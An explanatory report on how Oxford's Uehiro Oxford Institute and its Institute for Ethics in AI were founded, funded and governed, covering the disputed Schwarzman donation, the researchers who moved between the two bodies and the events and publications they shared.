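# The Uehiro Oxford Institute and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI: how the two are related

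## How the two institutes were founded, funded and governed

The Uehiro Oxford Institute and the Institute for Ethics in AI are research institutes at the University of Oxford, both led by philosophers, that work on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). This is the only subject of the Institute for Ethics in AI, but one of many at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which works on practical ethics in general, the branch of moral philosophy that applies argument to particular questions in areas such as medicine, technology and public policy. Both institutes exist because of private donors. A Japanese foundation has paid for practical ethics at Oxford for more than two decades, and an American financier gave the university £150 million in 2019, most of it for a building.

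The two institutes sit at different levels of the university. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, roughly what other universities would call a department, is one of several faculties in the Humanities Division. An institute can belong to a faculty or directly to a division. The Institute for Ethics in AI is part of the Faculty of Philosophy, whereas the Uehiro Oxford Institute is outside the faculty and belongs directly to the division. Its predecessor, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, was part of the faculty, so the faculty contained both the centre and the Institute for Ethics in AI from early 2021 to October 2024.

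### The Uehiro line

Eiji Uehiro set up the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education in 1987 to promote moral education in Japan. It has supported Oxford since 1999 through St Cross, one of the university's self-governing colleges, according to St Cross College's *Generous donation endows further scholarships in Practical Ethics at St Cross*. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2024-25*, its founding director, the moral philosopher Roger Crisp, writes that talks between the university and the foundation in the late 1990s led to a professorship of practical ethics, which the bioethicist Julian Savulescu has held from the start. Savulescu wanted the subject to reach further into the university and persuaded the foundation to pay for a research centre as well.

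According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *About Us*, the chair dates from 2002 and the centre from 2003. The foundation also paid for an annual series of three lectures. The centre's members could argue for whatever conclusions they liked, but the centre itself would not promote any doctrine.

Savulescu later took a second chair, at the National University of Singapore, while keeping the one at Oxford. Crisp then became the centre's director, as the centre announced in *Welcome to our new Director*. Crisp was a founding member and had chaired the centre's management committee. Crisp probably took over in 2023, since Oxford thanked Crisp in 2026 for three years of leadership.

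The Uehiro Oxford Institute replaced the centre on 1 October 2024. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024) credits a "transformative gift" from the foundation but doesn't state the amount. Crisp calls the gift an endowment, and the deputy director, Dominic Wilkinson, wrote that the foundation's support is now "in perpetuity". The gift pays for postdoctoral fellowships, senior appointments and graduate scholarships.

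The institute's researchers also have funding from outside the endowment. Savulescu, for example, is principal investigator of ANTITHESES, a research platform on deep disagreements about values in medicine, for which the health charity Wellcome awarded about £5.5 million. The project has partners outside the institute, so one can't infer the institute's own budget from the award either.

The new name dropped the words "practical ethics", as Crisp noted. He described the institute's question as "how should one live?" and argued that answering it requires experts from many fields besides philosophy. The institute also took on work outside research, including a form of ethics consultancy for groups facing hard decisions, which it offers according to need.

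### The Schwarzman gift and the Institute for Ethics in AI

The donor to the Institute for Ethics in AI is Stephen A. Schwarzman, co-founder and chief executive of the private equity firm Blackstone. In June 2019 the University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* described his £150 million gift as the largest single donation to the university since the Renaissance. The money would create the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, a building for seven faculties and a library, with a 500-seat concert hall and other public venues. The building would also house the institute, which would be part of the Faculty of Philosophy. Oxford did not say what share of the gift the institute would get.

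Some of the press reversed this emphasis. Kirka (2019), in *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies*, a report for the Associated Press, presented the whole sum as money for the new institute and added that it would "also" fund a humanities centre. John Tasioulas, the institute's first director, said in the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas* that the purpose of the donation was to house the humanities departments together, in a building that would also contain the institute and a cultural programme. Oxford announced in *Groundbreaking ceremony marks start of Schwarzman Centre construction* (2023) that a further £10 million had brought Schwarzman's total to £185 million, but none of these figures is the institute's budget.

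The Institute for Ethics in AI did have permanent jobs. Tasioulas explained that its members do not depend on "soft money", the short-term grants that pay for much academic research, and described a plan for five posts at associate professor or professor level. Tasioulas wanted such posts partly so that Oxford's other philosophers would accept the holders as peers. Other donors have probably contributed since, judging by the names of a McCord professorship and a Baillie Gifford scholarship on the institute's *Institute team* page.

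Oxford's pages give both 2019 and 2021 as the founding date of the Institute for Ethics in AI, because it was set up in stages. After the June 2019 announcement, the university named a first academic team in 2020, with Tasioulas, a philosopher of law and human rights from King's College London, due to start as director that October. The institute launched publicly in February 2021 with a panel on AI and democratic culture, according to the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's page *Institute for Ethics in AI*. Tasioulas also credits Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist and head of Jesus College, with a key role in the founding.

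The present director of the Institute for Ethics in AI is Edward Harcourt, a philosopher who works on the border of ethics and the philosophy of mind. Harcourt earlier directed research and strategy at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funding body. The appointment was initially interim, for 12 months, as the institute reported in *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*. The institute now lists Harcourt as director, without the word "interim".

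### Objections to the Schwarzman gift

In September 2019 an open letter opposed the donation. *Billionaire's Oxford donation sparks protest*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reported 42 signatories, while the Yale Daily News reported 94 from the Oxford community, including 23 faculty members. The letter tied the future building to "the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people" and asked the university to publish its checks on the donor.

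*Too Close for Comfort* (Jacob, 2019), an article in the student magazine *The Isis*, states the case most fully. The article discloses that Jacob belonged to one of the groups that signed the letter. One charge concerned housing. Leilani Farha, the United Nations special rapporteur on the subject, had accused Schwarzman of violating human rights by treating homes as financial assets. Blackstone replied that Farha had made "significant factual errors" and that its capital helps relieve a housing shortage.

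Another charge, made by the news site *The Intercept*, was that two Blackstone companies had cleared Amazon forest for a highway to a grain terminal. Blackstone denied owning any part of the road and argued that the terminal lowers carbon emissions by moving freight from trucks to boats. Jacob found some support for each side in an evaluation by the World Bank's investment arm. Its assessors agreed that river transport pollutes less, but expected natural habitat to be turned into farmland faster because of the port.

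Jacob's complaint about procedure is harder to answer. Oxford negotiated with Schwarzman for three years, under what became a non-disclosure agreement, and faculty members had no say before the announcement. A university committee reviewed and approved the donation, but the university refused to publish its findings, partly on the ground that disclosure would put off future donors. A university spokesperson said that the checks had been rigorous and had covered ethical, legal, financial and reputational matters, that the talks had to stay confidential until both sides signed, and that no gift may influence academic freedom or content. The checks may have been rigorous, but nobody outside the process can verify that. Louise Richardson, then vice-chancellor, was blunter on BBC radio: "Do you really think we should turn down the biggest gift in modern times?" (quoted in The Independent's *Trump-supporting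 billionaire gives Oxford University £150m to help stop AI destroying humanity*).

These objections were to the donor and to Oxford's vetting. Neither Cherwell nor Jacob reported any attempt by Schwarzman to steer the institute's research on AI, which had not yet begun. The gift was still drawing some criticism in 2026, when the news agency AFP visited the finished building for The Standard's *New Oxford academic centre symbolises UK's big donor era*. A classics student told AFP that they were less than thrilled about the gift but benefited from the building. The Uehiro gift seems to have met no comparable protest.

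### Faculty and division after 2024

Two job advertisements from the autumn of 2025, each for an institute manager at the same salary, show how the arrangement now works. The University of Oxford's *Institute Manager* (2025) placed the AI post in the "Faculty of Philosophy, Institute for Ethics in AI", at the faculty's address. A month later the University of Oxford (2025) advertised the Uehiro post with no faculty in the employer's name. The duties included developing a governance framework, financial plans and operating procedures for what the advertisement called a "new academic entity", which had been inaugurated a year earlier. A unit inside a faculty can presumably use much of what the faculty already has.

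Oxford gave no explicit reason at the launch for the Uehiro Oxford Institute's move out of the philosophy faculty. The most likely reason is Crisp's argument about breadth, since an institute that means to employ psychologists, lawyers and doctors alongside philosophers fits awkwardly inside a philosophy department. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the Institute for Ethics in AI also has a professor of law and a sociologist on its staff and has stayed in the faculty. Perhaps the endowment made independence affordable, or the foundation wanted it, but Oxford's announcements don't settle the matter. The move did not end the institute's connection with the faculty. Oxford promised "strong links" between them in the launch announcement, and the institute said in its first annual report that it expected its ties with Oxford's philosophers to be especially close.

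The Humanities Division is running the search for the Uehiro Oxford Institute's next permanent director, according to the University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*. Oxford advertised the job on 8 July 2026 as a permanent, full-time post, and applications closed on 2 September. The University of Oxford's *Director, Uehiro Oxford Institute* left the field of specialisation open and asked for experience of interdisciplinary work and "a commitment to philosophical methodology", so the next director need not come from a philosophy department. Crisp's term ended in the autumn, and he remains at the institute as a senior research fellow. Thomas Douglas, Oxford's Professor of Applied Philosophy, became interim director on 1 October. As of early December 2026, Oxford does not appear to have named a permanent director.

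The institutes' separate locations reinforce the split. The Schwarzman Centre opened to academics on 13 October 2025. The University of Oxford's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford* (2025) lists its occupants as the Faculty of Philosophy, six other humanities faculties, the Institute for Ethics in AI and the Oxford Internet Institute. The Uehiro Oxford Institute, which belongs to the whole division, did not move, so it works apart from most of the division's faculties. It occupies much of two floors of Littlegate House, an office building in St Ebbe's Street, and gained some space there, including a lecture room, when most of the art historians on the second floor left for the new humanities building. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026), Crisp wrote that the institute was "actively considering" ways to get closer to the Radcliffe Observatory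 Quarter, the site of the Schwarzman Centre.

### The comparison with medical ethics

In 2019, the University of Oxford justified an institute for AI ethics by arguing that the humanities had helped to guide the debate on medical ethics "30 years ago" and that society would need them even more for machine intelligence. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *About the Institute* makes the same comparison, but with 40 years instead of 30, and says the institute aims to do for AI ethics what philosophers did for medical ethics.

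Either figure refers to a time well before 2003, so the model is an earlier generation of philosophers, not the Uehiro Centre. But by 2019 Oxford's practical ethics centre was sixteen years old, with a bioethicist in its founding chair. The announcement of the Schwarzman gift does not mention the centre. If medical ethics was the precedent, it is fair to ask why the university did not enlarge the centre it had.

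In an interview with the Blog of the APA, Tasioulas was asked how AI ethics could become a field comparable to medical ethics. He found both encouragement and a warning in the precedent. Medical ethics, he said, tends to become thin and bureaucratic, a matter of sitting on committees, when it loses contact with philosophy. Its best contributors, such as Onora O'Neill, Jonathan Glover and Mary Warnock, worked on it as part of a much wider philosophical programme. AI is harder still because it affects law, war, art and politics as well as medicine, and no one can credibly be an ethical expert on all of them. Tasioulas therefore wanted people with a firm grounding in a discipline who also know a particular domain well. That is a reasonable case for permanent posts in a philosophy faculty, but a weaker one for a separate institute, since the Uehiro Centre was in the same faculty and could have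 held such posts too.

Tasioulas, the first director of the Institute for Ethics in AI, credited the warning about thinness to Julian Savulescu, an Oxford colleague who held the Uehiro chair. Both agreed that applied ethics goes wrong when it drifts away from philosophy. The Uehiro institute has since left the Faculty of Philosophy, though Crisp says in the 2026 report that it grounds all its work, practical as well as theoretical, in "rigorous philosophical reflection and argument". Its next director will have a good deal of influence over whether it can keep to that as it hires from other disciplines.

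## Researchers who moved between the institutes or belong to both

Two researchers have left Oxford's practical ethicists for the Institute for Ethics in AI. Carissa Véliz, who works on privacy, moved in 2020, and Thomas Mitchell, who works on trust, moved in 2025. Two doctoral students, Bryce Goodman and Helena Ward, are listed by both institutes. No staff member is on both the team list in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's 2025-26 report and the Institute for Ethics in AI's current team page.

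### The first team of 2020

The Institute for Ethics in AI did not recruit heavily from the Uehiro Centre, although both were in the same faculty. The first team had seven members, according to *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*, by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Tasioulas came from King's College London, though he had earlier taught at Oxford for 12 years. Véliz became an associate professor, as did Milo Phillips-Brown, who came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Of the two postdoctoral fellows, Ted Lechterman came from the Hertie School in Berlin and Carina Prunkl from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity. The other two were doctoral students, whom the faculty did not name.

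The faculty described only one of the seven, Véliz, as a Uehiro researcher (one of five if the unnamed students are left out). Prunkl's case is slightly less clear because the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Placement Record*, a list of where former members went, includes three researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute. The two centres evidently had close ties at some stage. But Prunkl is not on the list, and there is no good reason to count her as a Uehiro recruit.

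### Carissa Véliz

Véliz took her DPhil at Oxford as a student of the Uehiro Centre. The placement record gives her first job as the centre's Research Fellow in Responsibility and Healthcare. She was also a research fellow at the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities, another Oxford research centre. An older University of Oxford profile calls her a research fellow in digital ethics at both centres. That may have been a later title or a looser description of the same job, since her papers from those years combine the two subjects. Hertford College's *Professor Carissa Véliz* lists a 2020 article on privacy, personal responsibility and the case for collecting less data in medicine. In 2019 she wrote about sugar taxes with four co-authors, including Julian Savulescu, the holder of the Uehiro chair.

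Véliz's article "Three Things Digital Ethics Can Learn From Medical Ethics" also appeared in 2019. The three things were ethical codes, ethics committees and respect for autonomy, judging by the summary in Experientia's *Five short papers on online privacy by Carissa Véliz*. Oxford used the same comparison with medical ethics that year to justify the Schwarzman institute. Véliz was already working out what the comparison meant in practice as a researcher at the Uehiro Centre, and the new institute hired her. She seems to have had a higher opinion of ethics committees than Tasioulas did.

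The associate professorship came with a tutorial fellowship at Hertford College, where Véliz teaches undergraduates moral philosophy, philosophy of mind and AI ethics. She still holds both posts. In 2021 she, Prunkl, Phillips-Brown and Lechterman published a two-page article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* on "black-box" algorithms, whose workings their users can't inspect. So the new team was publishing in the older field of medical ethics from the start.

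Véliz continued to work on privacy when she moved between the institutes. *Privacy Is Power* (2020) is the book that links her two employers. She published a full philosophical theory of privacy, *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance*, in 2024, and has since turned to prediction in *Prophecy* (2026).

### Where Véliz wrote *Privacy Is Power*

Véliz must have written nearly all of *Privacy is Power* (Penguin, 2020) while she was at the Uehiro Centre. She had published a 3,600-word essay with the same title in the online magazine *Aeon* on 2 September 2019. The book came out on 24 September 2020, and its author's note still lists her posts as research fellowships at the Uehiro Centre, the Wellcome Centre and Christ Church, an Oxford college. Her new title appears on 8 October, above her *We need to stop the data economy* (2020). Publishers usually need months to turn a manuscript into a book,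 so she hardly had time to write much of it in the new job.

She was still adding material in 2020. Literary Hub's *What Does Privacy Really Mean Under Surveillance Capitalism?*, which appears to be an extract, mentions a man wrongly accused of theft "earlier this year" because of a facial recognition algorithm. This was Robert Williams, whose case became public in June 2020. She probably added this before the move too.

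None of this makes the book a Uehiro project, since Véliz had two other Oxford affiliations at the time and her Uehiro post was nominally about healthcare. The Institute for Ethics in AI then held a launch for the book, and its *A ticking time bomb* links to a recording. From October 2020 onwards, interviewers introduced her as a member of that institute, so a reader who came across the book in 2021 would naturally have taken it for the new institute's work.

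### The argument of *Privacy Is Power*

In *La privacidad como instrumento de resistencia colectiva* (2021), a shorter Spanish version of the argument, Véliz begins by imagining a master key that opens your bedroom, your wardrobes, your diary, your medical data and your correspondence. She asks whether it would be reasonable to make endless copies and give one to everybody you meet. She thinks that people who hand over personal data online are doing much the same.

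Véliz argues in Boston Review that the more someone knows about you, the more they can influence you. A company that knows what a voter fears can choose the message that will keep that voter at home, and Véliz gives the targeted messages of the 2016 American election as an example. Personal data is therefore a kind of power. On this view, society will be free only if citizens keep their data, because the wealthy will rule if companies hold it, and some form of authoritarianism will result if governments do.

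Véliz denies that people may each decide for themselves whether to give this power away, because those who tell companies about themselves also give away details about others. Someone who takes a genetic test, for instance, reveals something about their siblings. She therefore sees privacy as a collective matter, like voting, and wants both laws and better habits to protect it. She aims to end the data economy, the trade in personal data that pays for much of the internet.

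Véliz's examples don't all fit her thesis equally well. When the fitness company Strava published a map of its users' exercise in 2018, it exposed the sites of secret army bases, a clear case of data giving power to whoever reads it. In the facial recognition case, the algorithm picked out the wrong man, so the harm came from a mistake about him, not from knowledge of him. She argues that protecting people's privacy would have prevented both harms. That may be true, but a more accurate algorithm would also have prevented the second.

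A more serious objection is that personal data does much good. The Philosopher, a journal that held a public conversation with Véliz about the book, asked how to weigh privacy against the use of data for the economy, public health, security and science. Medical researchers learn which treatments work by studying the records of large numbers of patients. If data is power, that includes the power to cure people, and the people who gave up their data often benefit too.

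Véliz mainly objects to the trade in data, and a hospital can study its patients' records without selling them. But she also gives a reason to worry about well-meaning collectors. In an interview for the University of Oxford, *It's even a danger from the point of view of national security*, she recalled the Amsterdam population registry, which members of the Dutch resistance tried to burn during the Second World War to keep it from the Nazis. The attempt largely failed. In her view, the Dutch were wrong to collect so much personal data and to have no easy way to delete it in an emergency. The officials who compiled the registry meant no harm, but a later and worse government might misuse such data, and a fair account of its benefits has to include that risk.

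This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a good purpose makes data safe, but it is less helpful on how much data to keep. A cancer registry is useful partly because it holds records for decades, and collecting little and deleting easily would make it less useful. The Amsterdam example shows that keeping data carries a risk people tend to overlook, but not that the risk always outweighs the benefit. That has to be argued case by case, and the argument for keeping data is often strong in medicine.

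### Thomas Mitchell

Mitchell moved between two postdoctoral jobs. He finished his doctoral thesis on the nature and rationality of trust at the University of St Andrews in 2022 and joined the Uehiro Centre the same year. There he worked on a project about the right to mental integrity, led by Thomas Douglas. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Research Fellow in the Ethics of Persuasive Digital Technologies*, he studied how technology can get people to believe or do things, especially by bypassing their reasoning. His examples included clickbait, echo chambers, targeted advertising and addiction to social media. He and Douglas also wrote "Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online", which, as its title indicates, considers the possibility that persuasion can be wrong even when it appeals to reason.

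Thomas Mitchell became a research fellow at the Institute for Ethics in AI and a junior research fellow at Corpus Christi College at the start of 2025, as he writes in *Thomas Mitchell*, a profile for Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. At the institute he studies trustworthy AI. One of his questions, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Thomas Mitchell*, is whether an AI system's outputs can be assertions. This matters for trust because a person who asserts something vouches for it and can be blamed if it is false. If a chatbot's sentences aren't assertions, people who rely on them are in roughly the position of someone reading a thermometer, which can be accurate or faulty but doesn't vouch for its readings. He also asks whether an AI system's limited autonomy could allow it to change its own function, presumably because it's hard to call a system trustworthy if its function can change.

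The move returned him to the topic of his thesis and also continued his Uehiro work. He came to the Uehiro Centre with an interest in trust, worked on digital influence there, and brought both interests to his new job.

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's 2025-26 report calls Mitchell one of three Uehiro researchers who finished teaching a ten-week course on the ethics of technology in a women's prison in March 2025, but his own account and the AI institute's both put his move in January. The course would have begun around the time he left, so he had probably agreed to teach it beforehand. He seems to have kept working with his former colleagues for some weeks after he left, but this doesn't show that he held two posts at once, and the report doesn't include him in its list of the Uehiro team.

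### Bryce Goodman and Helena Ward

A doctoral student in philosophy at Oxford belongs to the faculty and to a college, and being listed by an institute as well is a looser connection. The Uehiro Oxford Institute says that its DPhil students take part in its teaching, research and conferences. A listing doesn't show that the institute funds the student or provides the supervisor, or that it is running a project with another institute that lists the same student.

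The Institute for Ethics in AI provides both Ward's funding and her supervisor. Her CV, published by the institute, lists an Ethics in AI Scholarship that fully covers her DPhil for three years from 2023, with Véliz as supervisor. Her master's thesis at University College London was about privacy and people's control over how they present themselves. She now studies intimate privacy and the particular wrongs involved in violating it. Her link to the Uehiro Oxford Institute seems to be more recent. Her page comes just after the one for the October 2024 inauguration in that institute's *All Pages* index, which appears to list pages roughly in the order they were created. Véliz may have introduced her to the institute, but that is a guess.

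Goodman's connection with the practical ethicists is much older than the Institute for Ethics in AI. Savulescu and Roger Crisp supervised his undergraduate thesis on genetic privacy and large medical data sets, according to his profile at the Uehiro Oxford Institute. The philosopher of information Luciano Floridi supervised his master's work on discrimination by algorithms and the problem of explaining their decisions. Like Véliz, then, he came to AI partly through medical data. He has also been chief strategist for AI at the Defense Innovation Unit, the part of the US Department of Defense that brings in commercial technology. His profile at the Institute for Ethics in AI lists him as affiliated with that institute, the Uehiro Centre and the Wellcome Centre, where Véliz also had a post. That page still uses the Uehiro Centre's old name, but the Uehiro Oxford Institute listed him again in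 2026, so the affiliation isn't just an outdated entry. Neither profile names his doctoral supervisor.

Goodman and Ward are among both the 19 doctoral students on the Uehiro list and the eight graduate scholars at the Institute for Ethics in AI. Five of those eight scholars are in computer science, law or population health, and Goodman and Ward are two of the three in philosophy.

### Honorary associates and moves in the other direction

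The Institute for Ethics in AI also has honorary associates, most of whom work elsewhere. One of the 14 people it lists as *Research Associates*, Maximilian Kiener, is on the Uehiro placement record. He was a Uehiro doctoral student, held fellowships at Oxford, and became a junior professor at Hamburg University of Technology in 2023. His research also spans medicine and AI. He first worked on consent, including consent to organ donation and to the use of AI in treatment, and then on moral responsibility for what AI systems do. Another associate, Charlotte Unruh of the University of Southampton, leads a project of about £250,000 on technology and meaningful work, in which Douglas is a collaborator. Neither case is a move between the institutes, and an honorary title is weak evidence of how often someone visits.

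The placement record has 20 entries for people who stayed at Oxford, and only Véliz and Mitchell went to the Institute for Ethics in AI. Others went to law, psychiatry, population health or medical ethics. Because the record covers only departures, evidence of arrivals has to come from elsewhere. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's 2025-26 report introduces six new researchers, and none of their biographies includes a post at the Institute for Ethics in AI. This imbalance is not very surprising, because the AI institute had new posts to fill in 2020, by which time the Uehiro Centre had been training ethicists for 17 years. The endowment that lets the Uehiro institute expand only arrived in 2024.

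Jen Semler comes closest to having moved the other way. She was a doctoral student at Reuben College, where Véliz was one of her two supervisors, and the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Jen Semler* lists her as a doctoral candidate. In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025), she argues that a moral agent need not be conscious, so an AI system could in principle be one. She thinks existing systems are not moral agents because they have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. She concludes that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to them, even if their answers are reliable, because doing so turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour.

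During her doctorate, Semler also ran experiments on how ordinary people think about moral agency and AI with the Philosophical Moral Psychology Lab, which is now part of the Uehiro Oxford Institute. She thanks both the lab and the Institute for Ethics in AI in her thesis. After a postdoctoral post at Cornell, she became a lecturer at Birkbeck, University of London. The Uehiro Oxford Institute now lists her as a member of the lab, but her job is at Birkbeck, and she was already working with the lab when she was Véliz's student.

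## Seminars, workshops and publications that involved both

Two researchers from the Uehiro Centre spoke at Oxford's first event for its new Institute for Ethics in AI, in November 2019. Members of the two institutes have since appeared in the same books and on the same panels, usually because an editor or a festival invited them. The institutes seem to have organised almost nothing together. The closest they came was a workshop on privacy and AI in May 2025, which the Uehiro Oxford Institute ran, listing the AI institute among the participants.

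### The first Ethics in AI seminars

Peter Millican, who founded Oxford's undergraduate degree in computer science and philosophy, convened three "Ethics in AI" seminars between November 2019 and February 2020, before the Institute for Ethics in AI had a director or any researchers. On the Faculty of Philosophy's page *Ethics in AI*, he explained that many people at Oxford worked on the subject but were scattered across departments and specialist centres, and that some didn't know about colleagues elsewhere in the university working on closely related problems. The new institute was meant to get these people talking, and the seminars were its first formal activity. More than 350 students and academics from over 30 departments attended.

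The first seminar, on 11 November, had eight talks in about an hour and a half, so none can have gone into much depth. The organisers mainly wanted to show what research was going on at Oxford, and they served refreshments afterwards so that people from different disciplines would meet.

Two of the eight speakers, Carissa Véliz and Thomas Douglas, came from the Uehiro Centre. OxTalks' *Launch of the Ethics in AI seminar series* (2019) billed them together for a single item on the place of ethics in AI, but they gave separate talks, according to *Ethics in AI Seminar* (2019), a page by TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre. Nigel Shadbolt, who was leading the early work on the institute, began with its background and aims. Véliz then spoke on the place of philosophy in AI ethics, followed by Douglas, who described the AI ethics research already under way at the Uehiro Centre, which was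 in the same faculty as the new institute. The organisers evidently regarded the centre as part of what the institute would build on. Nothing in the talk titles suggests that anyone discussed how the two would divide the work.

Neither of the next two seminars had a Uehiro speaker. In January 2020, Allan Dafoe and Carina Prunkl of the Future of Humanity Institute spoke on AI governance, and others covered automation, propaganda and the news, according to TORCH's *Ethics in AI Seminar* (2020). The February seminar covered health, but TORCH lists speakers from two other Oxford centres for medical ethics, the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities and the Ethox Centre. Across the series, two of the 21 speakers came from the Uehiro Centre and six from the Oxford Internet Institute. The centres were probably just taking turns, since the Uehiro Centre had already presented its work. Véliz and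 Prunkl were both on the new institute's first academic team later in 2020, so the seminars had introduced at least two of its future staff to the rest of the university.

### Uehiro speakers at the AI institute's own seminars

The Institute for Ethics in AI later ran its own research seminars, and a few of the speakers had Uehiro connections. In October 2023 Brian Earp, then at the Uehiro Centre, gave a talk on how people assign credit and blame for work produced with generative AI, and on whether it matters that the AI was personalised to its user. In 2024 Earp and several colleagues published a study of the same question across four countries. The Uehiro Oxford Institute lists the study on its page for Counterfactual Assessment and Valuation for Awareness Architecture (CAVAA), a European project on AI systems that are aware of the world around them. Earp therefore seems to have presented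 Uehiro research at the AI institute before it was published.

Edmond Awad, whom the Uehiro institute hosts as a research fellow, spoke in February 2024 on how people perceive AI "in the wild", though the programme gave Awad's affiliation as Exeter's business school. Maximilian Kiener, a former Uehiro doctoral student, spoke in 2022 on taking responsibility for AI. These talks are among several dozen on the events list of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, where most speakers come from other universities, other Oxford departments or technology companies. They show that researchers at the two institutes know each other's work, as one would expect of people working on the same subject at the same university.

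### The May 2025 workshop on privacy and alignment

Chris Register, a Uehiro research fellow who worked on awareness in AI, won £6,640 from an internal Oxford fund for a two-day workshop called "AI, Privacy, and Alignment". Alignment here means getting AI systems to act in line with human norms and values. In its 2024-25 report, published shortly beforehand, the Uehiro Oxford Institute gave the dates as 15 and 16 May 2025 and said it expected researchers from Google DeepMind, the universities of Sheffield, Cambridge and Uppsala, the Sorbonne, and four Oxford groups, including the Institute for Ethics in AI.

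The workshop almost certainly took place. The Uehiro Oxford Institute reports on its CAVAA page that it hosted a workshop in spring 2025 under a slightly different title, "Privacy, Awareness, and Alignment in AI", with participants from the same five outside institutions. Someone from the AI institute probably attended, given the earlier announcement, but the page lists the university's own participants only as "Oxford".

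The revised title added awareness, the subject of CAVAA, and the Sorbonne and Uppsala were already partners in that project. So this looks like a CAVAA workshop to which the Uehiro institute invited others at Oxford. There is no sign that the AI institute helped to plan or pay for it.

Register hoped that the workshop would lead to practical guidance for people developing privacy-sensitive AI. The Uehiro institute does not appear to have published any such guidance, a programme or a list of speakers. Register left in August 2025, three months after the workshop, and Cristina Voinea took over the post. The departure may explain why no guidance appeared, although small workshops often produce only useful contacts.

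### *AI Morality* and two festival panels

The largest publication to involve both institutes is *AI Morality* (2024), a collection of essays for general readers by about two dozen contributors. Its editor, David Edmonds, is a writer and podcaster with a long-standing honorary post among Oxford's practical ethicists. The Uehiro institute counts five of its researchers among the contributors, with four chapters between them. Jonathan Pugh wrote on insurance, Binesh Hass on discriminatory intent, and César Palacios-González on robots as persons and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Gabriel De Marco and Douglas asked whether AI lets online advertisers control people.

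At least two authors, Véliz and John Tasioulas, the institute's first director, were on the staff of the Institute for Ethics in AI. There are five if we include Ted Lechterman, one of its first postdoctoral fellows, and two honorary associates, Kiener and Charlotte Unruh, though Kiener could equally be counted with the Uehiro Institute. On any of these counts, the book drew on both institutes, and Edmonds would have had trouble finding so many philosophers of AI in Oxford from only one. But Edmonds chose the authors as editor, and the institutes did not publish the book jointly.

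The book led to a public event on 1 April 2025, during the Oxford Literary Festival. Edmonds chaired a discussion between three of the book's contributors: Véliz, the philosopher Linda Eggert and the economist Daniel Susskind (Oxford Martin School, *The Morality of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Susskind had also given a talk on work and meaning at the AI institute in 2022.

A year later the festival put Véliz on a panel with Katrien Devolder, the Uehiro institute's director of public philosophy, and Daniel Kodsi. Gary Francione chaired it in the Sheldonian Theatre on 22 March 2026. The topic was how philosophers can tackle pressing social issues when academic philosophy has become very specialised. Devolder's college, Reuben, announced in *Professor Katrien Devolder joins Oxford Literary Festival panel on pressing social issues* that she would draw on her work on laziness and on how people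 use the idea in debates about welfare, stigma and an "increasingly AI-driven world". AI was a side issue, at least in her part. The festival organised this panel too. The 2025 panel is more informative about the institutes because it was based on a book on AI with authors from both.

### The handbook and the journal

Véliz edited *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* (Véliz, 2024), a much bigger academic volume that covers 37 topics, from the right to internet access to the uploading of brains. Neil Levy, a Uehiro research fellow, wrote its chapter on fake news. There may be other Uehiro authors, but the contents pages don't list affiliations and many contributors have since changed jobs, so an exact count for each institute would be unreliable. Most of the contributors whose posts are easy to identify work outside Oxford, among them Shannon Vallor, Sven Nyholm and John Danaher. The handbook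 is an international reference work with an Oxford editor, and it is weaker evidence of a connection between the two institutes than *AI Morality* is.

In 2022, more than a year after joining the Institute for Ethics in AI, Véliz published "On Self-Presentation, Privacy, and Evil Online" in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, which the Uehiro institute edits. She was still writing for her former colleagues' journal, but it takes papers from all over the world. Jeffrey Howard of University College London, for example, who belongs to neither institute, gave a talk on AI-powered content moderation at the AI institute in November 2022 and later published an article in the journal arguing that social media companies have a moral duty to moderate content. His article was the journal's most-read paper in 2025-26, with 6,677 views. The field is small enough that the same people appear in both institutes'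 events and publications without anyone arranging it.

### AI events with other partners

The Uehiro institute held an AI ethics workshop in November 2025, but its named partner was Akita International University in Japan, not the Institute for Ethics in AI. Roger Crisp and Hazem Zohny hosted it. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, the workshop was about whether large language models can reliably carry out reflective equilibrium, a standard method in moral philosophy. Someone using this method starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise one or the other until the two fit together. For instance, a person might believe that doctors should always do what benefits the patient most, and then notice that this would sometimes justify lying to a frightened patient. They could add an exception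 to the principle or decide that the lie is acceptable after all.

A language model can easily produce text that looks like this process. It's less clear that it would reach the same result twice, or that it would revise a principle because of a good reason rather than the wording of the prompt. The topic would have suited the Institute for Ethics in AI well. It also suited the Uehiro institute, whose predecessor had developed a group version of the method, called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice.

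Akita was a natural choice because the Uehiro Institute's money comes from Japan, and Crisp has described its ties with Japan as one of the three "pillars" of its research. Members of the AI institute may have attended, but the Uehiro report doesn't mention any.

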